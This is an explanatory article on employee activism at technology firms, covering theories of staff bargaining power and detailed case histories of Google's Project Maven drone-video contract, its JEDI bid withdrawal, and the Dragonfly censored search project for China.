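# Employee Activism at Technology Firms over Military and Censorship Projects, and Its Effect on Company Decisions

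## How employees can influence what a technology company sells

Employee activism at technology firms means staff trying to change what their employer builds, or whom it sells to, for reasons other than their own pay and conditions. Public campaigns became regular in 2018, when employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce signed open letters against work for the US military, the police, border agencies and, at Google, Chinese censors. Later campaigns took place at OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and some staff have used the same methods to push for more research on AI safety.

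Managers responded differently to the early letters. Google announced that it would leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. Microsoft kept bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract that some of its staff had asked it to drop. The difference may be partly due to who had power over each decision and how much a protest could harm them.

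### Who takes part

Managers have the most influence over what a company sells because they choose the customers, write the policies and control promotion and dismissal. Employees also have some power, as *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) points out, because managers leave many design details to them, especially in research groups. Governments have influence both as customers and as lawmakers. Journalists tell the public what happens inside the company and report the public's reaction, which the company then sees.

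Investors have less influence than their power to replace the board suggests. The founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, hold a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares, and Facebook has a similar structure. In 2019, Amazon shareholders proposed that the board prohibit sales of facial recognition to government agencies. Amazon tried to keep the proposal from a vote, but the US securities regulator stopped it. The proposal then failed, and it would not have bound the board even if it had passed.

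### What staff can do

Most objections start small. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a teaching text, describes a likely sequence. An employee objects to a manager or to colleagues, and the manager either changes the request or replies that this is the job. The employee then gives way or objects again, and the manager threatens dismissal. Someone with a mortgage and a family may give way at that point, while someone who can easily find other work can hold out. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 68 of 181 software practitioners had received an unwelcome request. Most engineers would turn a blind eye, according to the survey covered in IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

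Software practitioners with ethical concerns have used several tactics to change or avoid work they object to. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 practitioners and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common worry, raised by 17 people. One researcher who feared surveillance cited a staff shortage to steer his project away from identifying faces and towards checking whether two pictures show the same person. Another practitioner, told to build a system for getting round spam filters, deliberately built a bad one. Some asked for a different project, and one employer had a rule that nobody had to work on software for military use. A developer of hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update.

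Money and visas held many of these people back. A foreign worker who loses a job while in the United States on an employer-sponsored visa may have to find another very quickly or leave the country. The participants volunteered for the study, so their accounts illustrate the range of what engineers do but don't show how often they do it.

The better-known protests move outside the firm. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* describes a pattern in which someone with access to a controversial project leaks it to a reporter, the news article starts an argument among staff, and an open letter turns general unease into a demand that managers can accept or refuse. The news article also makes it safer for others to speak, since none of them has to be the one who broke the story. Staff can go further than letters with walkouts, unions, and sit-ins, in which they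 occupy an office until managers respond or have them removed. The paper's rule of thumb is that actions requiring more commitment and risk from staff tend to have more effect. A quiet argument can also work, particularly where it gives managers a business reason to agree, as with the researcher who pleaded a shortage of staff.

### Voice and exit

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman divided responses to an objectionable state of affairs into voice, which means trying to change it from inside, and exit, which means leaving. Questions, letters, sit-ins and union drives are forms of voice, while resigning and turning down a job offer are forms of exit. Refusing a task falls somewhere between, because the employee stays but withdraws part of their labour.

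People who leave an organisation no longer share in what it does. Their departure can also send a signal that leads the group to change, according to Tufts University's guide *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. But leaving also removes critics, and Hirschman (1994) described voice as "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members go. Widder and colleagues found both effects among the engineers they studied. A client cancelled a project after one contractor resigned, apparently because the departure made the consulting firm look incapable. In another case, the company hired someone else, and the person who had refused the work wondered whether it would have been better to take it and do it badly.

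Threatening to quit often helps a protest more than quitting does, and the threat is most effective when the employee is hard to replace. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019, "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet". He explained that researchers were scarce, so each had a lot of power.

### Belfield's analysis of bargaining power

Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, opened *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) with that remark. He asked why AI researchers and engineers had been winning arguments with their employers, and whether they would continue to. His review covered 2013 to 2019 and included the campaign against autonomous weapons and the push for AI ethics and safety, as well as the protests inside companies.

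Belfield applied two bodies of theory. One concerns epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about how their field works. A standard example is the nuclear strategists who helped shape the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences. Such groups tend to persuade when the issue is new and uncertain, when data and technical questions are important to it, when they have access to decision-makers and get involved early, and when they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought these conditions broadly held for the AI community in 2020, but he expected its advantage to shrink as positions hardened and the subject became more political.

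Belfield's other framework treats AI staff as workers in a negotiation. The literature on bargaining defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side if there is no agreement, and to withstand one's own. Belfield took five factors that determine it from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's 2010 article on American and Japanese labour law, *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*.

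Employees' leverage depends first on what the company sells. A manufacturer with full warehouses can wait out a strike more easily than a seller of perishable goods. Belfield reasoned that technology products need constant maintenance, so managers cannot wait long. He added that companies selling to the public fear bad publicity, which makes Google more exposed than Palantir, a data-analysis firm that relies on large clients. This second argument is weaker because users who dislike a company's conduct may still stay rather than learn a new product, move their files and lose touch with contacts.

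Belfield counted only one factor against staff, the structure of bargaining. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis treat this as a matter of relative size, in which the larger of the union and the employer can outlast the other. Technology companies are very large and mostly have no union. They also use non-disclosure agreements, which limit what people can say in public even after they leave. US law adds to the difficulty because, as Dau-Schmidt and Ellis explain, the main statute on collective bargaining does not protect independent contractors or supervisors, and courts have interpreted it to exclude many professionals too.

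Both the nature of their work and the labour market favoured AI staff. Employers cannot keep a research laboratory going with a skeleton crew or quickly trained replacements. Replacements were also scarce in 2020, when estimates of the worldwide pool of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield noted that this could change if companies moved from research towards applying finished methods, because they might then need less skilled people, and universities were already training more of them.

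The last factor is commitment to collective action, which in an ordinary strike means whether workers will cross the picket line. Belfield rated it fairly high, citing several prominent resignations and a small British survey. In that survey, 16% of AI workers had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of technology workers generally.

Four of the five factors thus favoured staff. The list may fit these disputes imperfectly, because it comes from models of wage bargaining between a union and an employer. Everyone in a workforce gains from a pay rise, but a defence contract can divide employees, since some will want the work and many others will not care. Commitment therefore probably deserves more than a fifth of the weight in these disputes.

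### Employees as a third veto player

In an appendix, Belfield analysed military work in terms of "veto players", the political science term for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The status quo in 2020 was that the leading American AI organisations mostly did no research on autonomous weapons. The US government and the managers of several companies wanted closer collaboration, and they seem to have thought that only their own agreement was needed. When employees refused, they proved to be a third veto player. A change is easier to block when there are more players, when their positions are further apart and when each player is more united. Belfield found the positions far apart and the AI community fairly united, although he foresaw that the Pentagon's work on ethical principles for AI might bring the sides together.

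Treating employees as a collective veto player explains why a few thousand signatures could unsettle a very large company, but the idea has two problems. First, a collective veto player decides by majority, and the staff of a technology company never vote. Belfield could point only to "a significant group" of them who objected, and managers who find enough willing engineers can go ahead without the rest. Second, a veto protects whatever is already in place. Employees can defend the status quo by refusing before a company signs a military contract, but once the contract is running, it becomes the status quo, and they need managers to agree to end it.

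Belfield left open whether the supply of AI talent would catch up with demand and whether the community would hold together as it grew. He did not predict whether supply would catch up, because demand might grow just as fast. Newcomers would not have spent years at the same small conferences, which could weaken cohesion, but more of them would have taken university courses in AI ethics, which could strengthen it. A larger pool of workers would reduce their influence, since it makes each person easier to replace and agreement harder to reach. Five years later, Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, still drew on Belfield's argument to present AI engineers as having real political influence, but conceded that their resistance "seems to have lessened in recent years".

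### What counts as success

The effect of a protest is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done if employees had not objected. Researchers can observe only what the company did, so a record of its actions needs separate labels that make no claim about their cause.

| Outcome | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Project stopped | Ends its part in the work, or drops a plan before starting |
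| Project changed | Continues under different terms or with a different design |
| Project delayed | Continues later than planned |
| New company policy | Adopts a rule that also covers future work |
| No change | Carries on as before |

A case can fit more than one label. Durability, meaning whether a concession lasted, is a separate matter, since a company can drop a contract and bid for a similar one three years later.

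Substitution occurs when another supplier takes over work that a company gives up, so the project itself continues. Suppose that a mapping company sorts satellite photographs for a border agency. Six hundred employees sign a letter of objection, and the managers let the contract run out. A competitor takes over the next day with equivalent software. The project has stopped at the company, and the six hundred no longer have a hand in work they object to, but nothing has changed at the border. The likelihood of substitution depends on how many other firms can do the job. The scarcity of skilled people that gives staff their bargaining power can also make a replacement supplier harder to find.

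### Why causes are hard to establish

If the mapping company had been losing money on the contract and its managers had meant to drop it since January, the outcome would be the same, but the employees' letter would have had no effect on it. Outsiders could hardly tell, because companies rarely give their reasons, and the reasons they do give serve their own interests. Managers who were persuaded by a letter have a reason not to admit it, since that would invite more letters. If they had already planned to drop the contract, they may be glad to let staff think they were heard.

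Employee pressure also tends to coincide with other pressures. In 2020 IBM, then Amazon, then Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to the police. Hundreds of Amazon employees had asked for this two years earlier, without success. In the meantime, non-profit groups had campaigned, shareholders had proposed resolutions, and the killing of George Floyd by Minneapolis police had set off protests across the country. The companies were also watching one another, and Microsoft's president openly acknowledged the steps IBM and Amazon had taken. The employees' letter may have contributed to Amazon's decision, but the record is equally consistent with Amazon doing the same without it.

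The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Research on political movements has long had this problem. Amenta, Caren and colleagues noted in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (2010) that most studies find the largest movements had influence, but the largest movements are not typical. The well-known cases at technology companies are those that reached the newspapers. People inside AI companies say objections in project meetings are common, but these leave little record whether they succeed or fail, so the known cases could make employees seem either more or less influential than they are.

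*Do Protests Work?*, a review of research on protest, makes the general point that observational studies cannot separate protests that raised support for a cause from protests that happened because people already supported it. Similarly, employees are more likely to organise where they expect managers to listen, and those managers might have changed course after a private conversation. Better evidence sometimes comes from leaked messages that show what executives were worried about, a decision clearly made before the employees' letter, or a rival that faced the same outside pressure without a staff protest.

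## Google and the Pentagon's drone-video project, 2017–2019

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning, starting with drone video. Drones were recording more footage each day than analysts could watch. In *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, Conger and Cameron broke the news of Google's involvement. They described Maven's first goal as software that could detect vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. It would also let the military track individuals as they came and went from different places.

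The software finds objects in video, labels them by category, and tracks them, and an analyst then reviews what it has flagged. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the labels helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets, but the algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. Google's managers and the Pentagon relied on that distinction throughout the dispute. Many employees gave it less weight because an analyst's report can be an early step towards a strike.

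Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven day to day, told an industry audience in 2017 that the Pentagon could only build the system "with commercial partners alongside us". His team aimed to have software running within six months, and the military was reportedly using it against the Islamic State by December 2017.

### What Google supplied and what it hoped to earn

Google signed its contract in September 2017. When the deal became public, a spokesperson called it a pilot in which Google provided programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology was "for non-offensive uses only".

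Google's staff were more closely involved than that statement suggested. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), based on internal emails and a project timeline, reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, visited 50 people working on the project at a Google laboratory in October 2017. A Google team then travelled to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would test the product. Engineers were working with the military to improve it, including its user interface, and were considering "more challenging use-cases" beyond detecting, classifying and tracking objects.

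Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, had written in September 2017 that the whole deal was worth $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Black expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept interpreted the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, although Black's wording does not make clear whether Google would have received all of it.

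Maven also gave Google a way into a far larger market. Black called it "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to commercial cloud services. She was apparently referring to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Because of Maven, the Pentagon was already speeding up Google's security certification, which Black described as "priceless".

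Executives knew that the work might embarrass the company. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, warned colleagues that it was "red meat to the media" and worried that reporters would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons. The contract ran through an intermediary, ECS Federal, and barred press releases unless both sides consented. Black predicted that the news would come out anyway and asked whether it would be better for Google to release it on its own terms, but Google never did.

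### How the protest grew

Early in 2018, a group of respected engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap. An air gap physically separates a customer's computers from everyone else's, and government agencies want it for sensitive data. The engineers did not think Google should help the government wage war, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to them and said the company would postpone the feature. Another person familiar with the matter said the group had reduced the feature's scope. On the outcome scale, the project was delayed and perhaps also changed.

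These engineers became known inside Google as the "Group of Nine". Their refusal to build the air gap concerned future classified work rather than Maven itself, but current and former employees called it a catalyst for the larger protests. The refusal gave the engineers little direct control over the feature, because it was not technically difficult and Google could easily have found others to build it. Their influence probably came more from their standing among colleagues than from having rare skills.

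Most staff outside the cloud division learned about Maven only in February, five months after Google signed the contract. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer and activist, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to a *New York Times Magazine* account reproduced by the AI Now Institute. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to pick out people to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, thought that a lack of internal resistance would have crossed "a significant line". In their March article, Conger and Cameron reported that some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised important questions about the ethics of machine learning.

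Greene defended the contract at a company-wide meeting, but employees continued to object. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that by 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked the company to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

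The signers argued that a supplier remains responsible for its technology after selling it. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote, in a passage that the Software Ethics Casebook reprints. Truthout reported that they also warned the contract would make it harder for Google to recruit.

By mid-May the letter had over 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees had resigned or were about to. Gizmodo reported that their reasons included the ethics of AI in drone warfare, Google's political decisions and the loss of users' trust. *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (Common Dreams, 2018) quotes one who could no longer "in good faith recommend anyone join Google" and so saw no reason to stay. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who left in April after seven years, complained that managers had not explained the contract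 or how the military was using Google's software. He thought leaders had listened to employees more when he joined.

At about the same time, more than 90 scholars of AI, ethics and computer science published a letter calling on Google to end the work and support a treaty against autonomous weapons. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* names three of the letter's authors, one of whom had worked at Google.

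The 4,000 signers made up about 5% of Google's full-time staff. The rest included an unknown mix of supporters of the contract, people who did not care, and people who had never heard of it. Shanahan later said that some of the engineers on Maven "almost felt a little bit ostracized" by colleagues who criticised them for working with the military.

### The decision not to renew, and the AI Principles

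On 1 June 2018, Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, as quoted in Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The signers had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google chose to complete it, with about nine months remaining.

A week later Google published its AI Principles, which partly answered the request for a policy. Google listed seven general objectives, such as social benefit and safety, and four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. It ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, unless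 the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and technology whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This was much narrower than a promise never to build warfare technology. Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. This might be acceptable to employees who objected to drone strikes, but the letter's signatories had objected in its opening sentence to the whole business of war.

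The principles might not have ruled out Maven. A manager could argue that the software's principal purpose was to find objects in video, and that any injury would also depend on decisions by an analyst and a commander. A critic could reply that the military wanted to find those objects partly to attack some of them. Google also said it would consider whether it was selling general-purpose tools or developing custom ones. It publicly described Maven as free TensorFlow software for a pilot, which suggests a general-purpose tool, but the months of work with Air Force analysts look more like custom development. The decision not to renew the contract was therefore a firmer commitment on Maven than the principles were.

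Google also reserved the right to revise its promises, writing of "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". It removed the weapons and surveillance pledges in February 2025.

### The JEDI withdrawal

Greene's division kept pursuing JEDI after she gave up Maven. On 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google announced that it would not compete. Its spokesman said that Google "couldn't be assured" that the contract "would align with our AI Principles" and that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications, according to South China Morning Post's *Google drops out of Pentagon’s US$10 billion cloud competition*. The company added that it would have bid for parts of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*.

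The Tech Workers Coalition, which campaigns for employees to have a say in company decisions, credited "sustained" pressure from workers for Google's withdrawal. The workers' influence is harder to establish here than for Maven, because Google also had commercial reasons to withdraw. Only one award was available, and Google was badly placed to win it. It held only a "moderate" security certification, as NDTV noted, while Amazon and Microsoft were already cleared for more sensitive data.

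Employees may have contributed to that weakness. Bloomberg had reported in June that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without an air gap, which the Group of Nine engineers had refused to build. But Google was already behind its rivals on government security before that refusal, so the engineers at most kept it from catching up.

Later events also suggest that the ethical objection was not decisive. In December 2022, while its weapons pledge was still in force, Google accepted a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. This contract may have differed from JEDI in ways that mattered to Google's reviewers, but it was split among several suppliers, as Google had asked in 2018. JEDI counts as a project stopped, but employees probably had only a secondary effect on that decision.

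### How much the employees caused

The best evidence of why Google decided not to renew the Maven contract is Greene's own explanation. Three people at the June meeting told Gizmodo she said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company (Boing Boing, *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, 2018). She added that Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. The report is second-hand, but it comes from several people who heard her, and she was speaking to her own division rather than to the press.

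The backlash very probably changed Google's decision about renewing the Maven contract. Leaked emails show that the sales team expected the work to grow and to help Google win other contracts, and the Pentagon had just put another $100 million into Maven. A company in that position would normally seek a renewal. Greene told staff that Google had "always said this was an 18-month contract", which is the right length and could mean that the contract was going to end anyway, but the sales team's expectations suggest otherwise.

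"Backlash" could refer to the press as much as to staff, but press coverage was largely a means by which employees put pressure on the company, and only partly a separate cause. Much of the coverage depended on employees, since Conger and Cameron relied on people who were not authorised to speak, and the most newsworthy events were the letter and the resignations. In her June email to staff, Greene admitted that her $9 million figure had been wrong and explained that she had not corrected it earlier because the correction "would leak and start another 'press cycle'". Still, Li's emails show that executives feared bad coverage months before any employee objected, so newspapers might have damaged the contract without a petition.

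The academics probably made less difference. Their letter appeared almost six weeks after the employees' letter became public and less than three weeks before Greene's announcement. It may have added to managers' sense that the dispute would continue, and it came from the kind of people Google wanted to hire.

Concern about recruitment is a plausible reason for managers to have given way, and it fits Belfield's argument that scarce AI researchers have unusual bargaining power. A dozen departures were trivial for a company with roughly 80,000 full-time staff, but a reputation for weapons work could have deterred many more people from applying. However, the evidence for this comes mainly from the protesters, who had a reason to stress the danger, and Greene reportedly cited only the backlash in general.

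Google's secrecy made the protest stronger. *Clash of cultures?*, an opinion article on the defence news site C4ISRNET, argued that Google was leaving Maven partly because its employees "owned the message". Managers had said so little that staff learned about the contract from one another. Staff then found that their leaders had understated its value. Breisacher thought management was surprised by how controversial Maven became. If Google had announced the deal in September 2017, as Black suggested, some of the 4,000 might not have signed, though those who opposed all military work presumably still would have.

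The employees' influence on the AI Principles is less certain. Google had said in March, before the letter, that it was developing "policies and safeguards" for military uses of machine learning, so it would probably have issued some policy anyway. The employees' most likely contribution was the explicit exclusion of weapons, which was close to what the letter had asked for and which a company seeking defence contracts had little reason to adopt on its own.

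### The Pentagon's view and other criticism

Robert Work, who started Maven as deputy defence secretary, said three weeks after the announcement that Google's decision had alarmed him. He accepted the employees' premise that the technology might help the military take lives. "But what if it saves American lives? 500 American lives?" he asked (The Washington Times, 2018). Better video analysis might warn troops of an attack. *Google Versus The Pentagon* (Tadjdeh) found other current and former officials worried that the withdrawal could have "disastrous effects".

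*Google's decision to ditch Project Maven is a grave error* (2018), an opinion article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, called the decision a defeat for national security and for "the cause of limiting civilian casualties in war", arguing that Maven could make drone strikes more accurate. The employees also believed that Maven could improve targeting, which was one of their reasons for opposing it. The two sides disagreed over whether more accurate strikes would mean fewer civilian deaths or simply more strikes, and over whether Google should have any part in them.

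Both arguments depend on Google being hard to replace. If another company could supply equally good software, Google's departure would neither lead to the deaths Work had in mind nor prevent the strikes employees feared. The signers' point about their own responsibility does not depend on whether someone else would do the work.

Shanahan, who by then ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was calmer than Work when he discussed the episode in November 2019. He blamed a lack of openness on both sides, which had allowed "wild stories and assumptions" about Maven to spread, according to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*. He did not think the project was controversial to anyone "beyond some people who just don't like what we're doing", and he denied that it was a weapons project. He praised Google's team and said it had delivered products the military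 was very pleased with.

Work had hoped that Google's exit would not prove "a canary in the coal mine". Shanahan decided that it had been one, but he thought the same thing would have happened to another team if not to his, and that it was better to have the argument in peacetime than when the Pentagon was asking for help on the verge of a conflict. His reading of the protest was generous, but he treated the employees' objection as a communication problem, when many signers understood what Maven did and still opposed it.

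Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, shared the stage with Shanahan and played down the decision. He said Google had pressed "the reset button" while it wrote its principles and set up reviews, but that the decision concerned "a discrete contract" and did not mean Google was generally unwilling to work with the military. He had commercial reasons to say this to a national security audience, but his account matches the text of the principles and Google's pursuit of JEDI in the summer of 2018.

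By 2026 Google was working with the Pentagon again. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that he hoped Anthropic would drop its restrictions and keep working with the military, much as Google had done after Maven. In an interview during the war with Iran, published as *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare* (Albergotti, 2026), Cukor was still asking the question that had troubled Google's staff: "Where does the human belong in this process?"

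### Maven without Google

The employees' protest led Google to stop its work on Maven and adopt a new company policy, but it led to no lasting change in Maven itself. The data-analysis firm Palantir took over the work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Other large suppliers had been available from the start. Amazon competed for the original contract, and its cloud division already had some Maven work in 2017, according to Black's emails.

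The Pentagon could replace Google more easily than the scarcity of AI researchers might suggest, because several companies could recognise objects in video. Google had also agreed to finish its contract, which gave the Pentagon until March 2019 to arrange a successor. Cancelling immediately, as employees had demanded in their letter, would have been more disruptive, but it would also have risked a worse quarrel with a customer Google wanted to keep.

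Maven has since grown well beyond tagging objects in drone footage, and the Pentagon has made it a core military system with multi-year funding. The current version, the Maven Smart System, has included Anthropic's language model Claude, which the military had used on classified networks since July 2025. With language models, the US military could process five times as many targets a day, according to GZERO Media's (2026) interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven. Processing a target does not necessarily mean attacking it, but employees who feared in 2018 that a tool for labelling vehicles would become part of a larger targeting system were largely right.

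A contract once worth $15 million to Google became part of a much larger military programme, though the system's cost in 2026 is unclear. The Next Web puts Palantir's "Maven investment" at $13 billion, but does not explain whether this means contracts, spending or something else. The same article gives the Pentagon's entire 2026 budget for AI and autonomy as $13.4 billion, so the Maven figure is probably not an annual cost.

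The results at Google lasted longer, but they weakened over time. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found that success was often partial or reversible. They mention Maven as a case in which employee protests halted a contract. That is true of Google's contract, but the programme itself continued. Google returned to Pentagon cloud work after about four years and dropped its weapons pledge after less than seven.

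The protest may have had a more lasting influence on what companies expect from their staff. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 2026) suggested that OpenAI and Google might still fear a revolt like the one over Maven if they accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had afterwards closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, and that this made it harder for employees to organise.

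## Google's censored search engine for China, 2017–2019

Two months after Google announced that it would leave Project Maven, its employees discovered that it had been secretly building a search engine for China. The search engine, code-named Dragonfly, would have blocked websites and search terms that the Chinese government bans. Staff organised against it much as they had against Maven, but objections from Google's privacy team may have done more to stop it.

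### The service Google withdrew in 2010

Google launched a censored search service in China in 2006, and members of the US Congress soon called the company a "functionary of the Chinese government". In March 2010 it withdrew the service, citing Chinese efforts to limit free speech, block websites and hack its systems. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had spent six years of his childhood in the Soviet Union and argued inside the company for leaving. *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (Gallagher, 2018) quotes him as seeing "earmarks of totalitarianism" in China's censorship and its surveillance of dissidents. Ryan Gallagher broke the Dragonfly story for The Intercept, and most of the public evidence comes from his articles, which rely heavily on anonymous employees.

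Some people had joined Google partly because of its 2010 decision to stop censoring search results in China, so they saw Dragonfly, the censored search project, as a broken promise. The project's managers saw that China had more than 750 million internet users, most of whom could not reach Google. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in 2016, "We want to be in China serving Chinese users." He and a few other executives began discussing a censored search engine that year, and engineers started on a prototype early in 2017. According to The Intercept, work sped up after Pichai met Wang Huning, a senior adviser to President Xi Jinping, in December 2017. By August 2018 Google had demonstrated the app to Chinese officials.

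### How Dragonfly was to work

Google designed Dragonfly as a mobile app. Its first page of results would omit any site blocked by the Great Firewall, China's system for keeping out foreign websites, and the app would tell users that some results might be missing for legal reasons. The BBC and Wikipedia were among the blocked sites. Searches for blacklisted terms would return nothing. The blacklist included "human rights", the Mandarin terms for "student protest" and "Nobel Prize", and many phrases about Xi and other Communist Party leaders. Google would apply the same lists to image search, spelling corrections and suggested searches.

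To build the list of banned sites, engineers needed to know what people in China search for. They used 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google had bought in 2008 and that people in China could still reach. The site passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, China's most popular search engine, but Google appears to have stored them first. According to The Intercept's *Inside Google’s Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018), engineers took sample queries from 265.com, looked at the websites Google would list in response, and used a tool called BeaconTower to check which of those sites the Great Firewall blocked. They compiled a list of thousands of banned sites from the results and built it into the search engine.

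Dragonfly would also have exposed its users to surveillance. Prototypes linked each person's searches to their phone number, according to The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018). Anyone who searched for a banned subject could be interrogated if the police obtained the records. Google planned to run the service with a Chinese partner, whose data centres would probably be in Beijing or Shanghai. According to internal documents, the joint venture would be able to blacklist sites and searches. One source thought the partner could probably add terms to the blacklist without Google's approval, but could not confirm it.

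### The leak and the August letter

Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly before The Intercept revealed it on 1 August 2018. Managers had warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it outside the project. After the leak, managers cut off access to documents about Dragonfly and said nothing to staff for two weeks. Employees filled internal forums with arguments about it. Some thought Google could fight censorship better if it was present in China. A colleague born in Beijing, who had worked for Google there in 2006, called this naive and asked what the Chinese side would gain by letting the company back in.

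More than 1,400 employees signed a letter of demands, which BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine* reprinted in full. They called for a "Code Yellow", Google's standard process for urgent problems that involve several teams, in which an executive takes responsibility and the team reports progress at least weekly. The signers wanted:

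- an ethics review structure that included ordinary employees
- ombudspeople chosen with employees' input
- enough openness for each person to make an ethical choice about their own work
- published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air-gap security feature

The letter did not demand that Google cancel Dragonfly. Two employees who circulated it supported resistance to the project, but said they wanted something more general. They called it "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" to rely on individual employees to organise against each dubious project, and pointed out that staff could do so only if they had heard of the project.

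Dragonfly was an example of the problem. Engineers had been building it throughout the Maven protest, so employees were campaigning against one secret project while another advanced. Work on it also continued after Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, despite their clause on human rights. Belfield quoted the whack-a-mole complaint in his study of employees' bargaining power, but employees cannot use that power against a project they have never heard of. The proposed remedy, an ethics board, might also fail, because managers willing to hide a project from most of the company might hide it from the board too.

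Pichai told staff at a company-wide meeting in mid-August that Google did not plan to launch search in China in the near term. Executives interrupted the meeting when they realised people in the room were leaking it to reporters. Google later banned employees from streaming such meetings on personal computers, according to a source quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Quitting Over The Company’s Secretive China Search Project*.

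### Resignations and the public letter

By mid-September the August letter had over 1,700 signatures, and employees were circulating a list of seven people who said they had quit over Google's lack of openness. The best known was Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist in Toronto. He had not worked on Dragonfly, but his work on searches in different languages could have become part of it without his knowledge. Poulson resigned in August and at first meant to complain only inside the company, but he went public after Google failed to respond to 14 human rights groups that had asked it to cancel the project.

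Google described its work on Chinese search as exploratory and said it was "not close to launching". Poulson replied that this hardly mattered, because Google had promised not even to design technology that violated human rights. He also worried that engineers lose their influence once a product is ready, because a few managers can then decide alone whether to launch it. This concern applies to most software, because building it takes far more labour than launching it.

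On 27 November, Google employees (2018) published a second letter, this time with their names and job titles, and joined Amnesty International in demanding that Google cancel Dragonfly. "Our opposition to Dragonfly is not about China," they wrote. They feared that Google would find it harder to refuse other governments after making such concessions to China. Hundreds signed, far fewer than the 4,000 who had signed the Maven letter, but they took a greater personal risk by identifying themselves publicly.

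### The privacy team's objection

Google's legal, privacy and security teams normally review every new product before launch. In January 2017 the company gave the privacy review of Dragonfly to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for 14 years. He later described the review in The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality. When he heard that the reviewers planned to check whether hackers could break into the system and whether users would control their own data, he reportedly said, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

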